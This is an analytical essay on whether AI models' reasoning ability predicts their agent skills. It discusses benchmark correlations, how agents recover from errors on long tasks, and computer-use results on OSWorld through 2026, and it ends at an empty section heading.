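Burnham described two worlds that would both produce one dominant component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work, and the scores still rise together.

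AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, was better than any human at go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at one language task after another. In the deep world, an extreme form of the transfer view, better reasoning would always bring some autonomy. The contingent world is an extreme form of the separate-skills view, so a funder there could pay for better reasoning and get no autonomy with it.

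Burnham took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Burnham thought companies' spending on RL environments was stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

One test would be to write a benchmark for an unusual ability that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it follow general capability. They should if the correlations between benchmarks come from a deep general ability, but not if they are contingent on what developers chose to train for. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which abilities are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also tend to get more attention, which would bias the selection. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks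 can help answer* still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question.

### How a shared time trend produces a correlation

Suppose four labs each release one model a year. Every lab has a mathematics team and an agent team that share no staff, data or methods, and each team adds 30 points to its own score every year. These invented scores follow the labs for three years:

| Lab | Year 1 maths | Year 1 agent | Year 2 maths | Year 2 agent | Year 3 maths | Year 3 agent |
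|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 40 | 45 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 15 | 25 | 45 | 55 | 75 | 85 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| D | 25 | 20 | 55 | 50 | 85 | 80 |

Within any one year, a lab's rank in mathematics does not predict its rank in agent tasks. The squared rank differences add up to 10, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Across all twelve models, the squared differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/1,716, or about 0.90. A component analysis of the twelve models would assign more than 97% of the variance to one "general" component. Yet if a lab closed its agent team, its agent score would stop rising while its mathematics score rose as before.

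Real scores show a trend of this kind. *The Price of Intelligence*, also by Zhu, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and general capability across 757 models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares release dates with scores on single benchmarks, using Kendall's rank correlation, a similar measure that also runs from −1 to 1. Among the models compared, release date alone predicted rankings equally well on Terminal-Bench, an agent test of command-line tasks, and FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, with a correlation of 0.867 for each. It predicted rankings less well on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, with a correlation of 0.414.

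Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. Its time-horizon data covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

### Comparing models from the same months

The invented labs' correlation disappears when only models from the same year are compared. In the deep world it would remain, because a lab ahead in mathematics would also be ahead in agent tasks. Researchers can therefore compare models released within a few months of each other. If there are too few of those, they can estimate the expected reasoning and agent scores for each release date, calculate how far each model is above or below them, and correlate those differences between the two kinds of test.

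Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, controlled for release date across 19 models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but the correlations were still all positive and averaged 0.71. Much of the agreement between these tests is therefore not explained by release date, though none of the five is an agent test.

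Zhu's data do include agent tests. Zhu used factor analysis, which is similar to component analysis but counts only the variation the tests share. Adjusting for release date reduced the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to measure this drop well, and the 95% interval ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. After the adjustment, the rule Zhu had chosen in advance for counting factors still gave only one factor.

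When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four work benchmarks grouped on one, GPQA Diamond on another and a physics benchmark on the third. This is only weak evidence of a separate agent ability, because the factors were strongly correlated and a general-knowledge test that penalises wrong answers also grouped with the work benchmarks. That suggests their shared factor may reflect something other than agency, such as how well a model avoids guessing when it is likely to be wrong.

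Zhu also tried to predict each work benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks. The simple average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, but three of them were also work benchmarks. Zhu did not try to predict all four work benchmarks from the academic tests alone, which would come closer to answering whether reasoning scores are enough.

The correlation is weaker on some tests. *AgentVQA* (2026) introduces a benchmark of the visual understanding that agents need. On a subset of models, its rank correlation with GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, was 0.59. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on AgentVQA and fifth on GPQA Diamond. AgentVQA's spatial planning section had a correlation of 0.895 with a benchmark in which models act in a simulated physical world. Agent benchmarks may therefore measure a shared ability that science questions don't. That ability could simply be vision,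 although AgentVQA's correlation with a chart-reading test was only 0.44.

Adjusting for release dates can also remove too much. If better reasoning made each generation of models better at agent tasks, that effect is part of the time trend, and subtracting the trend removes it. A correlation that remains after the adjustment may only show which developers had the most to spend on both abilities. Zhu describes an earlier analysis by Ryan Kearns, on a leaderboard without agent tasks, in which adjusting for model size instead of date lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Comparing models of similar cost from the same months would deal with both problems, but few developers publish what their models cost to train.

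### Predicting agent scores from cheap questions

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict agent scores directly from cheaper tests to save money. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one SWE-bench Verified task cost about $1.19, while most questions that need only a single reply cost less than a cent. They collected 19 single-reply benchmarks, with almost 60,000 questions in total, and tested 14 models. The agent scores came from four benchmarks, all run in the same scaffold.

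For each agent benchmark, PACE works as follows:

1. It sets one of the 14 models aside.
2. It selects 100 questions on which the other 13 models' results best match their agent scores. Some of the choices also favour questions that capture the main differences between models across the whole pool.
3. It fits a formula that turns results on those 100 questions into an agent score.
4. It applies the formula to the model set aside and compares the prediction with that model's real score.

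Song and colleagues repeated this until every model had been the one left out.

| Agent benchmark | Task | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Research questions using the web and tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Repairing software from reports with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
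| SWT-Bench | Writing tests that expose software faults | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The rank correlations are more informative than the errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard method that Song and colleagues used for comparison had a mean error of only 2.8 points, even though its rank correlation was 0.15, close to random. The models' scores were evidently so close together that almost any guess near the average would have had a small error. PACE's rank correlation on that benchmark was 0.67, but it fell to 0.39 without a step that allows for chance variation in the agent scores.

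PACE is nevertheless better evidence than a correlation across many years. The models it covers, which include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, came out between about July 2025 and February 2026. A time trend can still inflate the correlation over seven months, but by much less than over the years since GPT-2.

Besides pure reasoning tests, PACE's question pool includes benchmarks of tool calling, planning, debugging and finding the right code in a repository. These measure parts of agent work separately, but PACE mostly did not rely on them to predict agent scores. The tool-calling benchmark supplied at most 12 of the 100 questions for any agent benchmark, and the debugging benchmark at most three. Planning supplied more, with 37 of the 100 for GAIA and 56 for SWT-Bench. The planning questions are written problems about which actions lead to a goal, and a model answers each in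 one reply without carrying out the actions.

The selection for SWE-bench Verified was stranger, because 63 of the 100 questions were visual puzzles or questions about images of web pages, although the benchmark's software repairs involve only text. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the basic programming questions, so those did little to separate them, while the visual questions separated them sharply. PACE selects questions that rank the models correctly, whether or not they use the same skill as the target. A visual puzzle can do this in the deep world because it measures the one ability behind everything, and in the contingent world because the labs that spent most on software agents also spent most on vision.

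Three of the four targets are also software benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of agent work. None of them requires a model to operate a computer through its screen, and tasks of that kind have some of the largest weights in the Claudiness component.

The choice of models also limits the result. The ADeLe Team, whose method rates the abilities each test question demands, points out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that nearly all the models in a sample share or nearly all lack. The same is true of any method based on differences between models. For example, years of practice may hardly predict which concert pianists play best, even though they all had to practise to become concert pianists. PACE's 14 models came out when agent training was already common, and several, such as Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Coder, were built for agent work. If all 14 had enough agent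 training, the remaining differences in their agent test scores could closely follow general ability, even if none of them could have done the tasks without that training.

Song and colleagues warn that their predictions may be less accurate for a model trained in a very different way. DeepSeek-R1 was such a model, and it gained far more in programming contests than in agent tasks. A formula fitted to the 14 newer models would probably have predicted much better scores on agent tasks than it got.

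## Is staying on course through a long task a separate skill?

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong, and one unrepaired mistake can spoil all the work after it. An agent can reach the end by making fewer mistakes or by repairing the ones it makes. Better reasoning should mean fewer mistakes, because it improves the choice at each step. It less obviously leads a model to notice a failed command, go back and try something else. Weak recovery may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 did much better in programming contests than on agent tasks.

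### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If errors on different steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

Now suppose the agent also notices and repairs a share r of its errors. A step then ruins the task only when the agent makes an error and misses it:

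P(success) = ( 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r) )ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and corrects 90% of its errors leaves 0.1% of its steps wrong (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001), the same share as an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right and corrects none of its errors.

| Steps right first time | Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
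| 99% | 90% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.9% | None | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 90% | About 6,900 steps |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An agent with a chance p of leaving no error at each step succeeds with probability s on tasks of length

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When errors are rare, halving their rate roughly doubles the length of task that an agent can finish. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% can therefore have this effect, though the gain would look trivial on a short test.

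Fewer errors and better repairs have the same effect in this formula, so an agent's success rate is not enough to determine whether it avoids errors or repairs them well. Nor is its time horizon, which METR calculates from success rates alone.

### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, regardless of the task or any earlier errors. Real tasks differ in how well they suit an agent. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it finishes 57% of the tasks instead of 37%, because all the errors fall in the same half.

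METR's repeated attempts at each task show this kind of clustering. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% if the attempts were independent.

One error can also cause or hide others. An agent that misunderstands a shop's discount rule may write faulty code and then a faulty test that the code passes. Rereading the work will not help until the agent realizes it misunderstood the rule. The share of errors an agent repairs therefore depends partly on how well it reasons, which makes the two routes to a longer horizon less separate than the formula suggests.

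### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need for a task, its success rate has a half-life, and doubling the task's length squares its chance of success. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failure in any part can make the whole attempt fail, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

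People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Perhaps they were better at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord noted that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern, since the weaker ones drop out early.

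The half-life model also implies that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, or about a third. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Across models, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at the narrow end of that range.

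The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons shows how unreliable agents are on tasks well within their 50% horizon, but it doesn't measure how poorly they recover from mistakes. In the half-life model, better recovery lengthens both horizons by the same factor, so the 80% horizon stays at about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the two horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%. Either better reasoning or better recovery could have produced that result.

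A few odd failures can also widen the gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an unremarkable 80% horizon. A comment in the LessWrong thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* suggests that failures on tasks shorter than a minute may have shortened the model's 80% horizon considerably. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), estimates from METR's task suite are becoming more sensitive to modelling assumptions as agents complete more of its tasks.

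Hamilton (2026) tried to measure recovery from the shape of the whole curve, using a standard formula from the study of survival:

S(t) = exp( −(t/λ)^κ )

S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and λ sets the overall scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If κ is below 1, the rate seems to fall as a task goes on, so an agent that survives the start is likely to finish. Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Larger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no lower. Hamilton tentatively interpreted this to mean that models made fewer errors with scale but did not gain the human ability to become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

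In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the failure rate was probably not constant. If κ measures recovery, these results favour the view that staying on course is a separate skill, because recovery did not change while nearly everything else improved.

But κ may not measure recovery. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and 320 minutes on the other half, and its risk of failure per minute is constant within each task. Its average success rate would be 73% on 20-minute tasks and 25% on 320-minute tasks. Nearly all its successes on the long tasks would come from the easier kind, but someone who read the two figures as one curve would conclude that the risk per minute fell by more than three quarters after the first 20 minutes. Zhao proves that the curves Hamilton fitted are compatible with a risk that falls,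 stays constant or rises within each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide a better test. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row on a one-hour task as once on a four-hour task of the same kind. Its ordinary 50% horizon should therefore be four times the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts. If the risk of failure fell during a task, the ratio should be even larger. In an analysis that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría found a ratio of only 2.3 to 2.4.

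Zhao's own analysis found no clear evidence of a falling risk in any model. For five frontier models in METR's original data, it favoured a risk that rises somewhere within the task, but in the newer data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The same pattern could also appear without a rising risk if human time is a loose guide to how hard a task is for AI. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Until they do, the difference in κ between humans and models is weak evidence about recovery.

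*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs in which nine models attempted generated tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step fitted the results best. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff shape, with strong models staying nearly perfect until the task reached some critical length. A constant rate gives no sign that the agents became less likely to fail at each step as the task went on. They may still have repaired some errors, since an agent that always repairs the same share of its errors also has a constant failure rate.

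### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues designed a long task that required almost nothing but execution. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list.

Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without a chain of thought, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate.

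To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When every earlier answer was correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn fell as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, so the length of the record was not the only problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the next token tends to continue the pattern it sees, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Larger models handled long records better but were no less prone to this effect. It also appeared in tests of web research, online shopping and household tasks in a text game.

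Reasoning models behaved differently. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. They also suggest that the models may have been less affected because the prompt left out their thinking from earlier turns, so they worked on each turn afresh. This second explanation seems at least partly right, because the models' thinking did not refer to their earlier answers, and deleting the earlier turns also helped models without thinking. If so, their accuracy depends on the scaffold as well as on the model itself. Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

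This result covers only part of recovery. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong. A model could therefore score well without ever fixing an earlier error. In real work, an agent that breaks a file on turn 10 and never repairs it delivers a broken file, even if it makes no further mistakes.

They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six. DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Yet METR gave R1 a time horizon only about two minutes longer than V3's. V3 could write out some reasoning in METR's scaffold, which narrows the difference between the two models, but R1's ability to carry out a long calculation without losing track evidently did little to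 improve its performance as an agent.

### Repeating an action and giving up

METR looked at recovery more directly by reading what agents had done. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and 32 by o1:

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
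| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The drop in repeated actions is probably too large to be due to chance, even in samples this small. It also fits what METR saw in the transcripts, where o1 was much more likely to adapt after a mistake. This is some of the best evidence that the first reasoning models were better at recovering from mistakes.

A model that stops repeating a failed action may give up instead of finding another way, and o1 gave up more often than GPT-4. Repetition and early abandonment together accounted for 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32, so by these counts, staying with a task and making progress was still the main difficulty.

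Because o1 succeeded on more tasks, its failures came from harder ones, and it may have abandoned tasks that GPT-4 could not have finished either. The table also counts only failures, so it leaves out mistakes that each model corrected in successful runs. More than a year of other improvements separates the two models, so long reasoning may not explain all of the drop in repetition.

DeepSeek-R1 is a more direct test of reasoning without much agent training. METR reported that R1 could sometimes write a medium-length program correctly in one attempt but failed to debug its own code over several. METR thought it would have done better by starting over. Although R1 tends to make fresh starts within a chain of thought, it did not reliably abandon a failing program. This was METR's impression from reading transcripts, not a measured rate, and debugging may have been harder because R1's earlier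 reasoning was deleted from the prompt.

### Going back to look again

An agent can also go off course by stopping too soon when information is missing. METR found that agents still struggled when they had to seek out information themselves or received no clear feedback. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents seek out information, using grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. It separates each problem's question from its facts, turns each fact into a longer document, and puts all 32,315 documents, from 7,323 problems, into one database. The agent receives only the question and has to search the database for the facts.

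For example, an agent might have to find the price of Alice's ice cream in one document and the price of her book in another, then add them to get her total spending. Zhu and colleagues kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved when given the documents, so a low score on the agent version is unlikely to reflect poor arithmetic.

| Model | Correct answers | Runs that found every needed document | Average searches |
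|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 53% | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 52% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 42% | 7.4 |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 42% | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 25% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 24% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 22% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 8% | 0.9 |

Models gave some correct answers without all the documents, so they must sometimes have inferred a missing fact, guessed or remembered the original problem. Even so, the models that searched most usually scored highest, counting each request for another page of results as a search. DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one search per problem.

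To study how the models searched, Zhu and colleagues grouped the documents by similarity and matched each search to the closest group. A search could stay in the same group, enter a new one or return to one the agent had left. Models that returned more often were more accurate, but many models seldom returned. Returning is useful when a later document shows that an earlier search missed something. In the example, an agent might find the book, realise that Alice had made another purchase and go back to the documents about food.

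The correlation alone doesn't show that returning helps. An agent needs at least three searches to leave a group and come back, so a model that averages fewer than three has little opportunity to return. The share of returns may therefore partly measure how long a model keeps searching. Zhu and colleagues also gave the agents an extra tool that encouraged them to return. This improved results more than forcing them to search for longer, which suggests that returning itself has some value. It also means that changing the scaffold can supply some of the missing behaviour.

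A low score might reflect a poor search engine instead of a poor agent. The tool returned five documents at a time, ranked by similarity to the query, and Zhu and colleagues had removed the main character's name from some documents to make them harder to find. Every model failed on the same 12% of the problems, which limits how much of the shortfall better persistence could remove. But all the models used the same search engine, so it doesn't explain why o3 found every document in 53% of runs and V3 in 8%. Agents were also limited to 50 searches, which could have stopped a few long runs, but the models averaged far fewer, so the limit can't explain much of V3's low score either.

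Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Kimi K2 helps separate the effects of reasoning from those of agent training. Gemini is a reasoning model, while the version of Kimi K2 tested was built for agent work and does not write a long chain of thought. They scored almost the same, but Kimi made nearly twice as many searches. Gemini's score may understate its ability because it gave its answer in the required format only 82% of the time, compared with 92% for Kimi. Formatting doesn't explain the difference in searches, though, and Gemini's long reasoning did not lead it to keep searching.

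### Tasks that take days

More recent agents can stay on course for much longer. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, built with METR, in which an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, one short of what the benchmark requires for success. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

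Without repair, compounding errors would make such runs unlikely to succeed. If a run took, say, 2,000 actions, an agent that got 99.9% of actions right but couldn't fix its errors would succeed 14% of the time. To have an even chance, it would need to average no more than one error in about 2,900 actions. An agent writing 16,000 lines of code surely makes mistakes more often than that, so it must be fixing most of them.

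MirrorCode makes mistakes unusually easy to find. According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program on any input and compare the output with its own, and it can check its code against visible tests any number of times. About a third of the tests stay hidden until the end, so it can't succeed by memorising the visible answers. METR saw agents struggle in nearly the opposite conditions, where feedback was unclear.

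Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a best score of 56% on MirrorCode when the benchmark launched in June 2026. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* attributes that score to Opus 4.7 and reports that every model failed the most complex tasks. Models may have seen some of the original programs in pretraining, but memory does not seem to explain most of the successes, since models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they did remember. In a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR described MirrorCode as less representative than the tasks in its own main suite.

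*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a test in which products grow through a series of requests, as they do for customers of the programming company Replit. Agents build 17 web products over 241 feature requests. A second agent then tests each finished product in a browser by following a set of test plans, 544 in all. A build succeeds only if it passes every plan.

The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. With an average of 32 plans per product, a 98% pass rate would give a working product about 52% of the time (0.98³²) if failures were independent. The actual figure is somewhat higher, as we would expect if failures cluster in a few builds.

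One family of models improved from 3% to 53% on the public products over three releases. Under the same rough assumptions, the pass rate on each plan would have to rise from about 90% to 98% to produce that improvement. Large gains on long tasks can therefore come from modest gains on their parts, without any new ability to recover.

Models seem to have improved much less at recovering from mistakes between one attempt and the next. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models learn from their mistakes when they play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported little evidence that they did. After losing a game, an agent has to work out which of many moves was wrong and what to do differently next time, whereas a failing software test points to a fault it can fix right away.

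### Did recovery come with reasoning or with training?

Reasoning training provided some of the ability to stay on course through a long task. Thinking stopped Qwen3 models from copying errors in their own history, and o1 was much less likely than GPT-4 to fail by repeating itself. A model also has to work out why something failed before it can choose a sensible fix, and producing a long chain of thought is good practice for that.

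But R1 had this practice and was still poor at debugging its own programs, probably because reinforcement learning rewards whatever recovery leads to success in the training tasks. A model trained to produce answers only has to repair its own text, while a model trained as an agent also has to respond to error messages, undo changes and search again after finding nothing. An agent that breaks something and then repairs it can still earn the full reward, so developers don't have to reward recovery separately.

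Developers can also deliberately train models to recover from mistakes. Sinha and colleagues trace the idea to a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues to use reinforcement learning to teach language models to correct their earlier mistakes instead of adding to them. Later researchers, including Kumar and colleagues in 2024, trained models specifically to correct themselves. Those methods start from the model's own text, so they don't show whether the skill carries over to work with files and websites.

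This evidence suggests that much of the ability to diagnose a mistake came from reasoning, but that reliably acting on the diagnosis took practice with tools. Opus 4.7's long runs can't confirm this, because Anthropic trained the model both to reason and to act. The conclusion depends heavily on evidence from R1, and METR's scaffold may have made R1 look worse at recovering from mistakes than it was.

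## Does operating a computer screen need its own training?

An agent that rebuilds a program for MirrorCode works with code, commands and test results, which are all text. Many office programs have only a visual interface, so an agent has to operate them through the screen, mouse and keyboard, which AI companies call computer use. The Claudiness component is some evidence that reasoning scores may be a poor guide to this skill.

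### Locating and deciding

Suppose the shop with the faulty discount rents its billing software from another company, so the agent can't edit the code. It has to change the rule on a settings page instead.

1. The scaffold takes a screenshot and adds it to the prompt.
2. The page has a menu with the entries Products, Promotions and Payments. The model decides that Promotions is the likeliest place for a discount rule.
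3. The model estimates where that word is in the image and requests a click at those coordinates, say 640 pixels across and 212 down.
4. The scaffold clicks there, waits a few seconds for the page to change and takes another screenshot.
5. The model checks whether the new page is the one it expected. If a list of products has opened instead, the click probably landed one row too high, and the model has to go back.
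6. On the right page, the model changes the minimum order from four items to three, clicks Save and looks for a confirmation.

Reasoning training should make a model better at deciding which entry to choose, in this case Promotions. Finding the word's position in the image, which researchers call grounding, depends on vision and measurement. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the other.

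Some systems use one model to plan and another to find things on the screen. Simular's Agent S2 used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the first job and UI-TARS-72B, a screen-operating model from ByteDance, for the second. On OSWorld, the best-known test of computer use, Codesota's *OSWorld* lists 24.6% for UI-TARS-72B alone, 28% for Claude alone and 34.5% for the two together, even though Claude alone was allowed twice as many steps. Agent S2 also added a memory and a separate manager role, so better locating may not explain the whole gain.

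### From 12% to 86% on OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 tasks in real web and desktop programs, including an office suite and an image editor. When the agent stops, a script checks the state of the computer. People completed 72% of the tasks, and the best model completed 12%. The models mainly struggled to find the right place on the screen and to understand how the programs worked.

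Most of the later scores below come from Steel, a site that tracks benchmark results. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure is from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended*, and the last score is from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original study | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% |
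| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| | People | 72.4% |

The test conditions also changed over time. In July 2025 the benchmark's maintainers repaired faulty tasks and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. Developers also allowed different numbers of steps, and OpenAI's agent scored only 32.6% when it was limited to 50. Changing the scaffold can affect the score as much as changing the model. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic later measured 78.5% for the same model after revising its zoom tool and the limit on tokens per turn.

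By 2026 the leading models had passed the human score on OSWorld, but its tasks take people only about two minutes. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals instead of only the final result. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and some of the models' failures still came from mistaken clicks.

### Longer tasks and the 2026 leaders

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts from email, charges from a bank website and employee details from an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain.

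Each task has about 27 checkpoints. The strict score counts only tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for those it passes on unfinished tasks. These are some of the leading results that Steel had collected by November 2026, with XLANG Lab's best result from June for comparison:

| System | Partial score | Strict score | Tester and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
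| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google, offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab |

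Most of these rows can't be ranked against each other because the testers used different tasks, graders and scaffolds. The two Snorkel AI runs are the fairest comparison between companies, and in them Opus 5 scored about four points higher than Sol on strict completion. The list doesn't include OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at under a third of the cost.

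In the failed runs that XLANG Lab examined, agents forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. Clicking was no longer the main problem. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and repairing their own errors. They show the same weaknesses on long tasks without a screen.

GPT-6 Astra's scores also suggest that locating elements on the screen is no longer the main obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find a named element in a screenshot, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The error rate fell by about two thirds, but the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 rose only from 65.7% to 72.6%. The time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40, so better locating may have helped speed more than completion.

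Screens still cause some difficulties of their own. Among the tasks XLANG Lab expected to take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents. In one, a pop-up advertisement drifts across a hotel booking page. The model identifies the close button, but the button moves before the model can click it. More deliberation can make this kind of failure worse, because it lengthens the delay between the screenshot and the click.

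### What developers did to improve the scores

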